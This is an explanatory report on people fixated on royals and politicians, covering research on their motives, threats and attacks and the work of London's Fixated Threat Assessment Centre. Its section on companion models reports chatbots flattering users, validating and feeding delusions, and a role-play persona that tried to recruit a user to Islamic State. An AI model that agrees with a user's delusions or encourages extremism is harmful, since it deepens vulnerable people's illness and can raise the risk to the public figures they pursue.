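# People fixated on public figures and their use of conversational AI

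## What fixation is and why chatbots matter to it

Public figures receive letters, emails and visits from strangers, and a small number of those strangers become obsessed with them. Psychiatrists and police call such people fixated. Many have a serious, untreated mental illness. Some write for years, some turn up at an office, a palace or a private home, and a very few attack. Some now also confide in chatbots, and specialists who assess threats of violence have begun to worry about how this affects them.

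An invented example shows how such a case can develop. Colin, a 44-year-old warehouse supervisor, loses a housing appeal, writes to the housing minister about it and gets a form letter back. He writes again, then weekly, then most days, and his letters grow longer and add new grievances. In the second year he notices that the minister wears a green tie on the days after a letter should have arrived, and concludes that the tie is a reply. By then he has lost his job, and his sister has stopped visiting because he talks about nothing else. One morning he takes a train to the minister's constituency office and waits outside for five hours. Staff call the police, and nobody is hurt.

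Most fixated people never attack anyone. Most mentally ill people are not violent either, and are much more likely to be victims of violence, as Farnham (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked with fixated people for twenty years, told a British public inquiry. Schizophrenia does raise the risk of committing violence, particularly in combination with substance abuse. No study has yet followed a sample of fixated people and recorded their chatbot use, so any view of how chatbots affect fixation has to rest on related evidence, such as older police files on letter-writers, chat records from a handful of criminal cases, and experiments with users who are simulated or not fixated.

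### From preoccupation to approach

The New Zealand Ministry of Health, which helps run a unit for cases of fixation, defines it as an obsessional preoccupation with a person, place or cause that someone pursues to an irrational degree. It adds that the fixated person is often the one who suffers most. The minister has lost very little compared with Colin, who has lost his work and his sister.

Colin also has a grievance, a lasting sense of having been wronged, and he demands redress. If he continues for years, sending more and more letters and making claims far out of proportion to one housing appeal, psychiatrists would call him a querulant. Many fixated people have no grievance and write out of love or to ask for help.

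His train journey counts as an approach. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) defines an approach as any uninvited attempt to get physically near the person, whether or not it succeeds, including loitering, following and appearing at a home address. Researchers study approaches because attacks are too rare to study directly and nearly every attack requires an approach. But most approaches, like Colin's, end without violence, so a factor that predicts approach does not necessarily predict violence.

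It is harder to estimate how often letters lead to an approach than the published figures suggest. *Abnormal attentions toward the British Royal Family* (2010), by James and colleagues, examined 132 people who had sent abnormal communications to the royals, 79 of whom had also approached them. But the team had selected police files to get roughly equal numbers of each type of behaviour, so that proportion can't be applied to letter-writers in general. A review of 4,387 problematic contacts with the US Congress, which James and colleagues summarise, found an approach in 22.5% of cases. The royal study is more useful for comparing the two groups, and it found that people who went on from writing to approaching were more likely to be mentally ill than those who only wrote.

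### When devotion becomes a warning sign

Being preoccupied with somebody is not a disorder. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* that people fixate on their children, a football club or a singer without coming to harm. Spending a lot of time or money does not make a fixation a disorder either. A fan who follows a band across Europe every summer may have a job to return to and friends to travel with. According to Meloy (2026), in *Extremism, Terrorism, and Mental Disorder*, a fixation is pathological when it causes the person's working and social life to deteriorate. Other signs are a growing inability to leave the subject alone, angrier and more strident opinions, and an increasingly hostile view of the person or cause they are fixated on.

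Meloy, an American forensic psychologist, counts this kind of fixation among eight warning behaviours that tend to precede a planned attack. The other seven are planning or preparing the attack, taking on the identity of a warrior or an earlier attacker, a first act of violence unrelated to the plan, a burst of activity around the target, telling a third party about the intention (leakage), desperation that seems to leave no alternative, and a direct threat.

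*Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* (Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse, 2025) cites a retrospective estimate that fixation preceded 81% of 377 targeted attacks. The share of fixated people who go on to attack is far smaller, and that is the figure a police officer holding Colin's letters needs. Meloy writes that fixations are very common and do not predict an attack on their own.

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by including people who had not gone on to violence. It surveyed 257 online volunteers who admitted to having threatened somebody. Fixation on the target was reported by 89 of the 133 who later became physically violent (67%) and 38 of the 124 who did not (31%). But in a statistical model that included all eight warning behaviours, preparation, the burst of activity and first-time aggression predicted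 violence, and fixation added nothing further. The survey is of limited use here because it asked only whether people had been strongly interested in the target and had often thought or talked about them, which is much milder than a preoccupation that leads to losing a job. About half the sample had also been violent, a far higher proportion than among people who write to ministers.

Threat assessment means judging from a person's current behaviour and circumstances how much danger they pose, in order to decide what to do. The person need not have made a threat. Farnham contrasts this work with the violence risk assessments that psychiatric hospitals carry out, which rely on long structured questionnaires and can take weeks. Threat assessment is quick, usually done by police, and meant to protect the target now. In Colin's case, an assessor would want to know why he travelled on that particular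 day, what he had with him, and whether he had begun to talk as if he were running out of options. The result might be a mental-health referral to a doctor or psychiatric service, or a criminal referral to police for investigation and possible prosecution.

Farnham considers it impossible to predict accurately which individuals will commit serious violence, because any attempt produces too many false positives. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC) in London, the joint police and psychiatric unit where Farnham works, received about 1,500 referrals in 2021. Suppose, for illustration, that three of those people would go on to commit serious violence. A test that caught all three and wrongly flagged only one in ten of the rest would flag about 153 people, 150 of them wrongly. No real test is nearly that accurate. *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers* (Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen, 2020)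 therefore calls the search for future attackers hopeless and argues for helping the whole group from which they come.

### Delusion and overvalued belief

Two people can write nearly identical letters to the same minister for different reasons. In *Cognitive‐affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment*, Meloy and the psychiatrist Tahir Rahman proposed that a pathological fixation is driven by a delusion, an obsession or an extreme overvalued belief.

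Delusions and hallucinations are the main signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. A woman who hears the prime minister's voice coming from her radiator is hallucinating. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with conviction against clear evidence and that nobody in their community shares, such as Colin's belief about the green tie. If someone showed him that the minister wore the same tie for years before Colin's first letter, he would explain it away.

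An overvalued belief is extreme too, and may be just as false, but other people hold it, and the believer defends it with passion and builds a life around it. Meloy's example is the young man who killed nine members of a church prayer group in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. His white supremacism was no private invention; he had taken it from a movement with many adherents, and complained that the rest of them did nothing but talk on the internet. (The remaining driver, obsession, is an intrusive thought that the person does not want and tries to suppress, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder.)

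Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues collect several ways to distinguish delusions from overvalued beliefs. Delusions usually come on suddenly, while overvalued beliefs develop gradually. An overvalued belief fits the person's existing values and personality, and they can explain it more or less coherently. People with overvalued beliefs also tend to care a good deal what others think of the belief, and are pleased or annoyed by their reactions, whereas people with delusions tend not to care.

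The difference matters for treatment and in law. Meloy writes that delusions and obsessions often respond to medical treatment, but extreme overvalued beliefs have no medical treatment at present, so psychiatrists have to work through the person's family and social relationships instead. An antipsychotic drug may rid Colin of the idea that the tie is a message, but no drug has a comparable effect on white supremacism. Colin may still have a grievance after treatment, because the drug would not resolve his housing appeal. A delusion can also excuse a defendant from criminal responsibility, while a belief borrowed from a movement does not.

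Which driver is more common depends on who is counted. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence* (2024), an article on Meloy's website, identifies overvalued belief as the most common driver of pathological fixation. The Fixated Research Group, whose study of royal police files led to the London centre, reports in *What are our main findings?* that most fixated loners are mentally ill. The two statements are largely compatible if the first describes mainly people who plan attacks for a cause and the second mainly people who pester royals and politicians. People in the second group are the ones who write to ministers, and their prospect of treatment is better.

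The categories are in dispute. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, describes an overvalued idea as one that the person's culture does *not* share, which is almost the reverse of Meloy's usage. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues review critics who object that the newer concept is too broad and that clinicians can apply it only after a crime. Patients can also mix the two. Meloy describes a man with paranoid schizophrenia who has delusions about his body, finds a film about lizard people that seems to explain them, and comes to believe that the lizards have taken over his parents. The film has an online following, but the sensations and the conclusion about his parents are his alone. Colin can now get written agreement about the tie from a chatbot that writes like a person, but no community shares his belief. By the usual definition it is still a delusion, though he may no longer feel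 that he holds it alone.

### What a companion model adds

A companion model is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT therefore becomes one when a lonely person talks to it every night. Design still makes some difference. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to extremist users, found that products marketed as companions were more likely than general-purpose ones to give uncritical or emotional validation.

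Suppose Colin had such a program on his phone. His sister went home in the evenings and eventually stopped coming. The chatbot would be available at four in the morning and would keep answering, even at the three-hundredth message about the tie. Many chatbots also carry details over from earlier conversations. If he mentions the tie in March and a reply mentions it in May, he may mistake his own remark for corroboration. One threat assessor with psychiatric training told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots accumulate details from a person's messages and mirror the thoughts back, and can be "really good at the care and feeding of a delusion".

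Chatbots can also play roles. Millions of people use Character.ai, an app on which users create artificial personas and talk to them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, recounts how Jonathan Hall, the British government's reviewer of terrorism law, found a persona there that its creator had described as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. Hall then created a temporary Osama bin Laden persona himself. In the same way, a fixated person could in principle create an imitation of a politician or singer who never writes back, and receive replies from it.

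Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. The New Republic notes that makers have a commercial reason to allow it, because flattered users stay longer, though OpenAI partly rolled back ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 after a public backlash, and Anthropic announced large reductions in its model Claude that December. Older cases help show why sycophancy matters to fixation. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981, had become absorbed in the film *Taxi Driver*, and Mark Chapman, who killed John Lennon, in the novel *The Catcher in the Rye*. Both men read a great deal into works that were the same for everybody and could not reply. A chatbot's answers depend on what the user types, and an article for GNET argues that an unstable user may take its agreement for confirmation.

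The last feature is that nobody else is listening. Most people who carry out a targeted attack tell a third party beforehand, according to Meloy, and a relative or colleague who hears this can raise the alarm. Social media posts also have readers. Mother Jones notes that a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the company that runs it. If Colin told a chatbot what he might once have told his sister, she could not repeat it to a doctor, and it would go unnoticed unless the company's own systems detected it.

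Practitioners already believe they are seeing the effects. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation" to Mother Jones, in which vulnerable people go to chatbots for validation and also get help with a plan. The article draws on five threat assessment leaders, most of them anonymous. One described half a dozen recent cases, most of which involved possible violence at work rather than public figures. These accounts are a reason to look further, but they cannot show how many fixated people use chatbots and come to no harm, because those people do not reach a threat assessor.

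Evidence on mental illness more broadly points in the same direction, with the same gap. Gioino (2026) reports a Danish study in which chatbot use appeared to worsen delusions and mania in some people who were already ill, and researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, have examined the chat logs of people in what they call delusional spirals. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health). That would be about 560,000 of the more than 800 million users ChatGPT had in early 2026. The estimate does not show how many of them were ill before they started using it, or how many are preoccupied with a public figure. Clinicians in the same report also described patients who benefited from using chatbots to practise skills or as a non-judgemental sounding board.

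## Who writes to and approaches royals and politicians, and why

Much of what researchers know about fixated people comes from the files of the London police. Between 1988 and 2003, the unit that protects the British royal family kept reports on people who had sent the royals strange or threatening messages, or had tried to get near them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid for a study of these files, and *Stalkers and harassers of royalty* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2009) describes who these people were and what they wanted.

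The team read all 8,001 files and set aside the many that didn't involve fixation, such as those about suspicious vehicles, journalists or unlicensed hot dog vans. That left 5,702. In 59% of these the person had only written or telephoned. Another 24% had behaved oddly at a royal event or residence, 4% had done both, and 13% had got past a security barrier or tried to. This last group interested the researchers most, because anyone who gets past a barrier could in principle attack. They therefore drew at least 50 cases at random from each type of behaviour instead of sampling the archive evenly. They excluded people who were drunk, playing a prank or had climbed a palace wall to find somewhere to sleep, and ended up with 275 cases.

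Of these people, 230 (83.6%) showed signs of serious mental illness. The researchers counted someone as ill if the file contained an obvious delusion, disordered thinking, hallucinations, a feeling that an outside force controlled their thoughts or actions, or a hospital diagnosis. People who only wrote were less often ill (69.8%), and the sample contains too few of them, so the percentage is too high for the archive as a whole. Weighting each group by its share of the files gives about 75%.

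Palace staff passed on letters with odd formatting, bizarre enclosures or threats, but would usually have kept a lucid complaint about a lost court case in the correspondence office. The archive therefore probably contains too many people who were visibly ill and too few with a grievance. The researchers never met anyone they classified, and in 152 cases they had only police incident reports.

### Eight motives

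In 249 cases the file held enough information to identify a motive. Where someone had several, the researchers recorded the most prominent.

| Motive | Cases (share of 249) | Seriously mentally ill | Breached security or tried to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal identity | 67 (26.9%) | 100% | 51% |
| Friendship | 41 (16.5%) | 76% | 27% |
| Chaotic | 37 (14.9%) | 100% | 41% |
| Infatuation | 30 (12.0%) | 93% | 50% |
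| Advice | 28 (11.2%) | 75% | 18% |
| Help | 22 (8.8%) | 82% | 9% |
| Querulant | 16 (6.4%) | 13% | 69% |
| Persecution | 8 (3.2%) | 88% | 25% |

The largest group believed that they were royal. Seventeen thought they were the rightful king or queen, and 50 claimed to be relatives, often in long letters with family trees attached. They tended to walk up to the gates and demand entry to what they believed was their own palace. The police usually stopped them.

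People in the friendship group offered the royals their company and advice, and seemed not to notice how unlikely they were to accept. Of the 30 infatuated people, 14 had erotomania, here the delusion that a royal already loved them or was married to them. The other 16 understood that the royal had never heard of them but were confident of winning the royal's affection.

The 28 advisers told the royal family how to live and how to respond to political events. Nearly half were hostile, apparently because nobody followed their advice, but half of them never did more than write and none got through a barrier. Those who wanted help asked the royals to relieve personal hardship or protect them from imagined persecutors. Eight people thought a member of the royal family was organising the persecution. The chaotic group's writing and speech were so confused that the researchers could find no single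 purpose.

Querulants differed from the others in that only two of the 16 appeared mentally ill and none rambled, yet eight got through a barrier and three more tried. The researchers suspected that some had a delusional disorder that their orderly letters concealed, and thought that querulants could still plan effectively because they lacked the confusion of a more obvious psychosis. Colin's delusion about the tie would make him unusual among querulants.

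Sixteen people is a small group, and every percentage in the last column is inflated because the team deliberately sampled people who had committed a breach. The table is better for comparing motives than for estimating how often any of them leads to a breach. In *The Stalking and Harassment of Public Figures*, a police account of the research, Garratt and James add that people in the files who were pursuing a grievance were more likely to get close to a royal and to carry a weapon, though these associations were modest.

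Published figures for this research differ. In 2022 James and colleagues reprinted the motives with a total of 222 people, of whom 61 (24.5%) claimed a royal identity. *Abnormal attentions toward the British Royal Family* gives 222 as the number of people in the sample who had approached rather than only written. Of the 67 people who claimed a royal identity, six had only written, which leaves 61. But 61 is 27.5% of 222, and the reprinted 24.5% seems to come from dividing by 249 instead. The reprint also mentions 5,685 files and a sample of 365, which is close to the number of cases the team had drawn before it removed the irrelevant ones.

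A study of 107 people who had troubled the Dutch royal family found a different mix of motives. The chaotic were the largest group (30 people), followed by those drawing attention to a perceived problem (26). Fourteen claimed to be royal, nine wanted help, six offered advice and six blamed the royal family for their circumstances. Only six wanted love or friendship, compared with more than a quarter of the British sample. The categories do not match exactly, and Dutch officials may have kept different letters. Mental illness was about as common as in the British sample. Of the Dutch group, 75% were psychotic and another 11% had a mood disorder, according to *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* (James, Farnham and Wilson, 2014).

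Serious mental illness seems somewhat less common among people who write to or approach politicians than among those who do so with royals. American researchers found it in 39.6% of people who sent inappropriate messages to members of Congress and 59.6% of those who approached them. In the royal files, the figures were 69.8% and 86.9%. In a survey of British MPs, 192 of the 239 who replied had experienced intrusive or harassing behaviour, and they thought the person responsible was clearly mentally ill in 40% of cases. That figure reflects the MPs' impressions rather than clinical diagnoses, and only 37% of MPs replied.

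### Admirers of actors and enemies of politicians

Motives differ most sharply between people who write to actors and people who write to politicians. In two studies from 1991, the American psychiatrist Park Dietz and colleagues examined letters that 214 people had sent to Hollywood celebrities and 86 people had sent to members of Congress. James and colleagues report that 56% of the celebrity group idolised or worshipped the person they wrote to, while 2% were preoccupied with injustice to themselves. In the Congress group, 38% were preoccupied with injustice to themselves and 4% with love, marriage or romance. Writers most often cast the celebrity as a friend or acquaintance (36%) and the politician as an enemy, persecutor or conspirator (42%).

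Dietz's team used the letters to celebrities to develop a scale of risk factors for approach. When they tried the scale on the letters to Congress, it could not identify the writers who had made an approach.

### Why threats seemed not to matter

In several studies, people who made threats in their letters were less likely to approach the recipient in person than people who wrote without threatening.

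| People studied | Cases | Were those who threatened more likely to approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers to Hollywood celebrities | 214 | No difference |
| Stalkers of celebrities | 271 | More likely |
| Writers to Congress | 86 | Less likely |
| Capitol Police files, first study | 4,387 | Less likely |
| Capitol Police files, second study | 316 | Less likely |
| Capitol Police files, third study | 326 | No difference |
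| Writers to the British royal family | 132 | Less likely, except among those who breached security |
| Harassers of the Dutch royal family | 107 | Less likely |

The largest study shows that some specialists were mistaken when they concluded in the 1990s that threats were irrelevant, or even a good sign. It covered 4,387 files from the Capitol Police, who guard the US Congress, and 31.7% of them contained a threat. Among people who approached, the proportion was only 21.5%, but it was 42% among those who used or threatened to use a weapon, or who attacked or tried to attack.

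*Abnormal attentions toward the British Royal Family* also found that threats were least common among people who wrote and then approached without trying to breach security. Threatening language appeared in the messages of 1.9% of this group, compared with 15.1% of people who only wrote and 23.1% of those who wrote and then breached security or tried to. The 1.9% is one person and the 23.1% is six, so the exact values mean little, but angry and hostile content followed the same pattern (9.4%, 32.1% and 34.6%). Many people who turn up at a palace hope to be welcomed and have no reason to threaten the person they want to meet. They probably outnumber those who come in anger, which keeps the average for all approachers low.

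Some of the effect may be an artefact. The first Capitol Police study included people who had approached without ever writing, so they could not have made a threat in a letter. Several studies could not establish whether the threat came before or after the approach. The studies also defined threats differently. Dietz counted any offer to do harm, however implausible, while others counted only threats of physical violence.

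### Threats from the aggrieved and from people seeking a relationship

James and colleagues (2022) tested whether motive could explain these contradictions. They took 140 consecutive cases from a private risk-assessment company where security staff work alongside psychiatrists, and recorded the details as each case unfolded. They excluded 14 people who had approached without writing first, leaving 126.

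Fifty-one of these people were aggrieved. Another 42 wanted a relationship, either as clumsy suitors or because they felt entitled to one. The remaining 33 fell into groups too small to analyse separately. The researchers counted threats of many kinds, including threats to sue, go to the newspapers or keep writing. They also judged what each person was trying to achieve by threatening.

Of the 42 relationship seekers, 20 (48%) made an approach, compared with 14 of the 51 people with a grievance (27%). Nearly everyone with a grievance had made a threat, so the researchers learned little from whether someone had made one and more from what the person threatened and why.

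| | Aggrieved, approached (14) | Aggrieved, did not (37) | Relationship seekers, approached (20) | Relationship seekers, did not (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 93% | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| Indirect threat | 64% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Threat of physical violence | 64% | 30% | 15% | 41% |
| Threat meant to force the target to do something | 79% | 43% | 25% | 14% |
| Threat meant to cause distress | 7% | 38% | 0% | 32% |
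| Abusive language in the threat | 79% | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| Clearly defined future action | 93% | 51% | 35% | 43% |
| Major mental disorder, among those who threatened | 54% | 19% | 43% | 53% |

An indirect threat is a vague one, such as "You are going to be sorry." Among the aggrieved, every difference in the table except the first row was statistically significant. Among relationship seekers, only two differences were significant. Those who approached had made fewer indirect threats and fewer threats meant to cause distress. When the researchers pooled all 126 people, violent threats were no longer associated with approach. About 32% of those who approached had threatened violence, compared with about 31% of those who did not approach. Researchers who mixed motives in this way in an older study would have concluded that such threats were uninformative.

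Aggrieved people who approached had also made more threats, had been intruding for longer and had used more channels, such as letters, email and the telephone. They were more likely to have threatened aloud and to have used words such as "if" or "unless". Approach was not associated with deadlines, a recent escalation, the plausibility of the threat, or threats of suicide, legal action or damage to the target's reputation. Vague hints and clearly defined plans were both associated with approach, which is possible because one person can write both over the course of a year.

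Twenty-seven people in the whole sample threatened mainly to upset the recipient, and only two of them went on to approach. James and colleagues suggest that sending the letter is satisfying enough for such people. If members of Congress receive many letters like this, that would explain why people who threatened them were less likely to approach. Dietz's results fit this idea, since people who tried to frighten or worry a politician were also less likely to approach. But the older studies did not classify the purpose of each threat, so the explanation remains a guess.

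The findings rest on very few people. If one fewer of the 14 aggrieved approachers had threatened violence, the link between threatening violence and approaching would no longer have been statistically significant. The team also ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and advised caution about any result with a p-value above 0.01. By that standard, the better-supported signs among the aggrieved are abusive language, a clearly defined action, the number of indirect threats, long persistence and the use of many channels.

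The two groups also had different targets. Nearly three-quarters of the aggrieved pursued people at banks, well-known companies or non-governmental organisations, while 78% of the relationship seekers pursued actors, presenters and other performers. James and colleagues argue that motive matters more than the victim's profession, but they cannot fully separate the two in their sample, and few of the cases involved anyone like Colin's minister.

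### People who attacked

*The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) examined attacks rather than approaches. It covered 24 attacks on elected politicians in Western Europe, excluding those by terrorist groups. Twenty-five people died, 22 of them in two mass shootings. Ten attackers were psychotic, nine had political motives, four were drunk and one fitted no category. None was in love with the victim. Mentally disordered people committed most of the attacks that killed or seriously injured someone.

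In Britain, a man with a paranoid psychosis had written letters to various people for years and visited his MP, Nigel Jones, about 50 times. In January 2000 he came to the MP's advice session with a samurai sword and killed an aide, Andrew Pennington. In 2001 a querulant in the Swiss canton of Zug, after a campaign of letters, leaflets and court cases, shot 14 people dead in the regional assembly. The transport official who was apparently his target was unhurt.

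Eleven of the 24 attackers had given some warning, but the researchers found no case in which the attacker had directly threatened to kill the victim beforehand. The warnings were chaotic letters, lawsuits, posters and one man's attempt to set himself on fire outside the town hall. Three attackers indicated that another politician of similar standing would have been an equally suitable target. In an overlapping German study, Hoffmann, Meloy and colleagues (2011) found that a direct threat was the least frequent of seven warning behaviours. A protection unit that waits for a death threat against a named politician will therefore miss most attackers.

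Attacks on the royal family have been less deadly. *Attacks on the British Royal Family* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) lists 23 between 1778 and 1994, two of which caused serious injury. Thirteen involved firearms, but in six of those the gun had no live ammunition. Most attackers wanted to draw attention to a grievance, a political cause or themselves. Eleven were psychotic at the time, but even they usually had some real injustice to protest about, so the same person could have both a delusion and a political motive. Seven were teenagers. At least four attackers wanted notoriety. That motive may since have become rare in the United States, where Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* reports that the desire for fame was virtually absent across 56 attacks.

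Using approaches as a stand-in for attacks is a problem because these attackers differed from the people in the police files. *Abnormal attentions toward the British Royal Family* points out that people who approached were mostly fixated on the royal person and on a relationship they believed they had or would soon have. The attackers were mostly fixated on a cause. A checklist that predicts approaches well may therefore be best at finding people fixated on a friendship or family tie, who are not the main source of violence.

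### The dispute over mental illness

The US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000), a guide for police based on the project, concludes that assassins do not fit a profile. The 83 people ranged in age from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. About two-thirds were socially isolated, and almost all had a grievance. The guide treats an attack as the result of organised thinking and advises investigators to examine a person's motives and preparations.

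The project's academic paper, *Assassination in the United States* (1999), rejected the division of attackers into the political and the deranged as "a narrow and inaccurate view of assassination". The same passage, quoted by the political science website Good Authority, identified only one lone attacker, Sirhan Sirhan, who might have had a mainly political motive. Elsewhere the project concluded that a focus on mental illness "may not be useful in preventing assassination".

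The British group thought the project's own data was evidence against this. According to James, Farnham and Wilson, 61% of the 83 had a history of psychiatric problems and 43% had a history of delusional ideas, whereas surveys find psychosis in about 0.4% of the general population at any one time. (Their 2008 paper on royal attacks describes the 43% as deluded at the time of the attack, which is a stronger claim.) They also accused Fein and Vossekuil of using a legal definition of insanity instead of a medical one, so that anyone capable of planning counted as sane. European attackers had believed in underground killing factories and in machines that transmitted pain and lust, and some of them still planned their attacks. The planning was less elaborate than in the American cases. James and colleagues judged about six of the 24 European attacks to be spontaneous, and most of the others took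 days to prepare, not months.

Dietz and a co-author wrote that every adequately documented attack on an American public figure was carried out by a mentally disordered person who gave some signal beforehand. This does not hold for Europe, where nine of the 24 attackers had political motives and no known disorder.

Much of the disagreement depends on who the attackers are compared with. They are far more likely to be psychotic than the general public. But a protection officer is comparing letter-writers with each other, and serious mental illness was recorded in 84% of the royal sample, against psychosis in 48% of royal attackers and 42% of those who attacked European politicians. On these figures, illness does not help the officer identify which letter-writer will attack. The figures do not show that illness lowers the risk, because the definitions differ and the records of attackers are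 poorer. Psychiatric assessments were available for only half of the European cases, and some of the attacks on royals date from the eighteenth century.

In their paper on royal attacks, the British researchers James and colleagues agreed that mental illness is of little use as a marker of who will attack, and wrote that the American data resembled their own. They thought illness mattered because doctors can treat it, which is a reason to help all fixated people instead of searching for future attackers. Whether that is possible depends on the law. Many European countries provide public psychiatric care and allow compulsory treatment at a lower threshold than the United States does. American investigators without that option have more reason to concentrate on behaviour.

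Querulants are hard to manage with either approach. Most of those in the royal files did not appear ill enough for compulsory psychiatric treatment, and years of letters and lawsuits do not look like preparation for an attack. The gunman in Zug had a previous conviction for assault but no psychiatric diagnosis, and he held licences for his weapons.

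## Fixated Threat Assessment Centres and the case for treatment

The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre opened in London in 2006 as a result of the study of the royal police files. The Metropolitan Police and the National Health Service (NHS) run it together, and its detectives share an office with psychiatric nurses, social workers, psychiatrists and psychologists. It covers the whole United Kingdom but protects only certain people and places, chiefly the royal family, members of Parliament and a list of official buildings. Other units handle terrorists and protest groups.

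Much of what is publicly known about the centre's current methods comes from evidence to the Nottingham Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into Valdo Calocane's killing of three people in 2023. Calocane had paranoid schizophrenia, and the centre had looked at his case two years before the killings and taken no action. The witnesses included Farnham, one of the centre's psychiatrists, and Busby-McVey (2026), the police superintendent responsible for it.

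### From a letter to a doctor

Politicians and royals receive tens of thousands of bizarre messages a year, far more than the centre could read, so others do the first sorting. The centre gives one checklist to the staff who open a public figure's post and another to the police who guard buildings. Both ask about the person's behaviour, beliefs, motives and emotional state. Someone who confided only in a chatbot would not come to the centre's attention by either route, unless the chatbot's company alerted the police.

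If Colin's five-hour wait outside the constituency office met the criteria, the police would send the centre a report. A forensic nurse and a detective constable would read it together and try to work out what his behaviour meant, what he wanted and how ill he seemed. The detective would search police databases. Officer X (2026), in *First Witness Statement of DC Officer X*, lists the main things such a pair considers. They include threats, anger, delusions, a history of serious violence or harassment, earlier approaches, signs of planning, and a change in someone the centre already knows. (Officer X is a detective there whose name the inquiry has withheld.)

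Everyone referred gets an entry, called a nominal, in the centre's database. Many cases stop there, and the pair records why. The centre takes on a case only if there is evidence of mental disorder, fixation and threat. Colin's belief about the green tie would count as evidence of mental disorder, and his daily letters as evidence of fixation. The centre would have to judge whether a long wait outside an office amounts to a threat.

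If the centre took Colin on, it would rate his case as low, moderate or high concern, and a consultant psychiatrist or psychologist would review the rating. When James and colleagues described the system in 2014, staff had to rate each case on the day the referral arrived, even if they knew very little about it. They had to respond urgently to a high rating and promptly to a moderate one. More than half of referrals were rated low, and the centre left those people alone because, in its experience, intervening could make a low-concern case worse. Cubitt, Morgan and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Targeting fixated individuals to prevent intimate partner homicide* that contact from the authorities may itself provoke someone.

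The centre's NHS staff would then look up Colin's family doctor in a national database and telephone the surgery or the local mental health team. Confidential medical details stay on NHS computers, and the nurses can share them with their police colleagues only when this is in the public interest, usually to prevent serious harm. According to James and colleagues, the centre often gives a patient's clinicians more useful information than it gets from them. A psychiatrist who sees a patient every two months may not know that he writes threatening letters between appointments, or may think the letters harmless and quaint.

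Farnham writes that the centre has no statutory function and that its psychiatrists neither detain nor treat anyone. Local doctors make those decisions. The centre can send them information, attend their meetings and press for an assessment, which Farnham calls "catalysing" local care. A team reviews open cases every week. A consultant must approve each closure and check that the file contains a final concern level and a summary in case the person comes back.

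Farnham says the centre received about 1,500 referrals in 2021 and rejected about a third of them. Busby-McVey's police evidence gives totals of 1,118 for 2020–21 and 1,812 for 2021–22, and the share that did not qualify for further assessment has varied between 24% and 36% since 2019. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on how many referrals concerned people who had made an approach, which Farnham estimates at a third and Busby-McVey at an average of less than 12%. Referrals reached 3,118 in 2024–25, though part of the increase came from a new computer system that logs each one separately.

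### The man who blamed a phone mast

James and colleagues illustrate the process with an anonymised case. A 53-year-old man emailed his MP, with a copy to the prime minister, warning that "someone will have to die" unless the situation was resolved. Within two hours, staff at the centre had learned that he had a conviction for assaulting a neighbour, had campaigned for years against a mobile phone mast in his road, had recently left the MP's office in anger, and owned a shotgun. They rated the case as high concern, and local police took the gun away that afternoon. His GP told the centre's psychiatrist that he had once been in hospital with a possible psychosis and blamed the mast for his daughter's cancer. His wife had left three months earlier and taken their daughter.

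The police could not arrest him for the email, because it did not directly threaten any particular person. The next morning a psychiatrist and a detective from the centre in London went to his house with local officers and a social worker. He was polite and promised not to hurt anyone, and the social worker saw no cause for concern. The psychiatrist and detective were still worried, because he had argued on his website that citizens could use violence against a criminal government, and he had already lost his job and his family. They asked the local psychiatrists for an urgent assessment, which was arranged for the following day. That night he threw a stone through a window of the MP's home and terrified the MP's wife and children.

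Police arrested him and he went from court to a psychiatric hospital. A month later the hospital needed the bed and discharged him without planning aftercare. He stopped taking his medication, and within about a week he was back at the MP's house. During a second, longer stay in hospital, he received antipsychotic drugs and psychological therapy, and a social worker helped him with his debts. He left under an order that required him to continue treatment. Six months later he had a part-time job, was seeing his daughter regularly and had stopped contacting the MP.

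The authors chose this case to illustrate their approach, so it is not evidence of how often the approach succeeds. Some of the details are also awkward for them. The man went into hospital only after he was arrested, and his first admission had little lasting effect. The team had also assumed that he was probably deluded when he claimed to have been a special forces soldier, a policeman and a lawyer, but all three claims were true.

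According to Busby-McVey, the centre's own staff now rarely make home visits. They usually work from documents and local reports, which makes this kind of mistake harder to notice.

### What happened in 100 cases

The main outcome study covered 100 consecutive cases that the centre had rated as moderate or high concern. James and colleagues report that 86 of the people were psychotic. Eighty-one had received psychiatric treatment before, 57 had been compulsorily admitted to hospital, and 49 were still officially patients of a community team.

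| Outcome after the centre intervened | People |
|---|---|
| Compulsory admission to hospital | 53 |
| Voluntary admission to hospital | 4 |
| Care from a community psychiatric team | 26 |
| Care from a GP | 4 |
| Continued management by the centre alone | 4 |
| Arrest and prosecution | 2 |
| Could not be traced | 2 |
| Deportation | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

The centre initially rated 21 of these cases as high concern and 79 as moderate. By the end of the first year it rated 80 as low and 20 as moderate.

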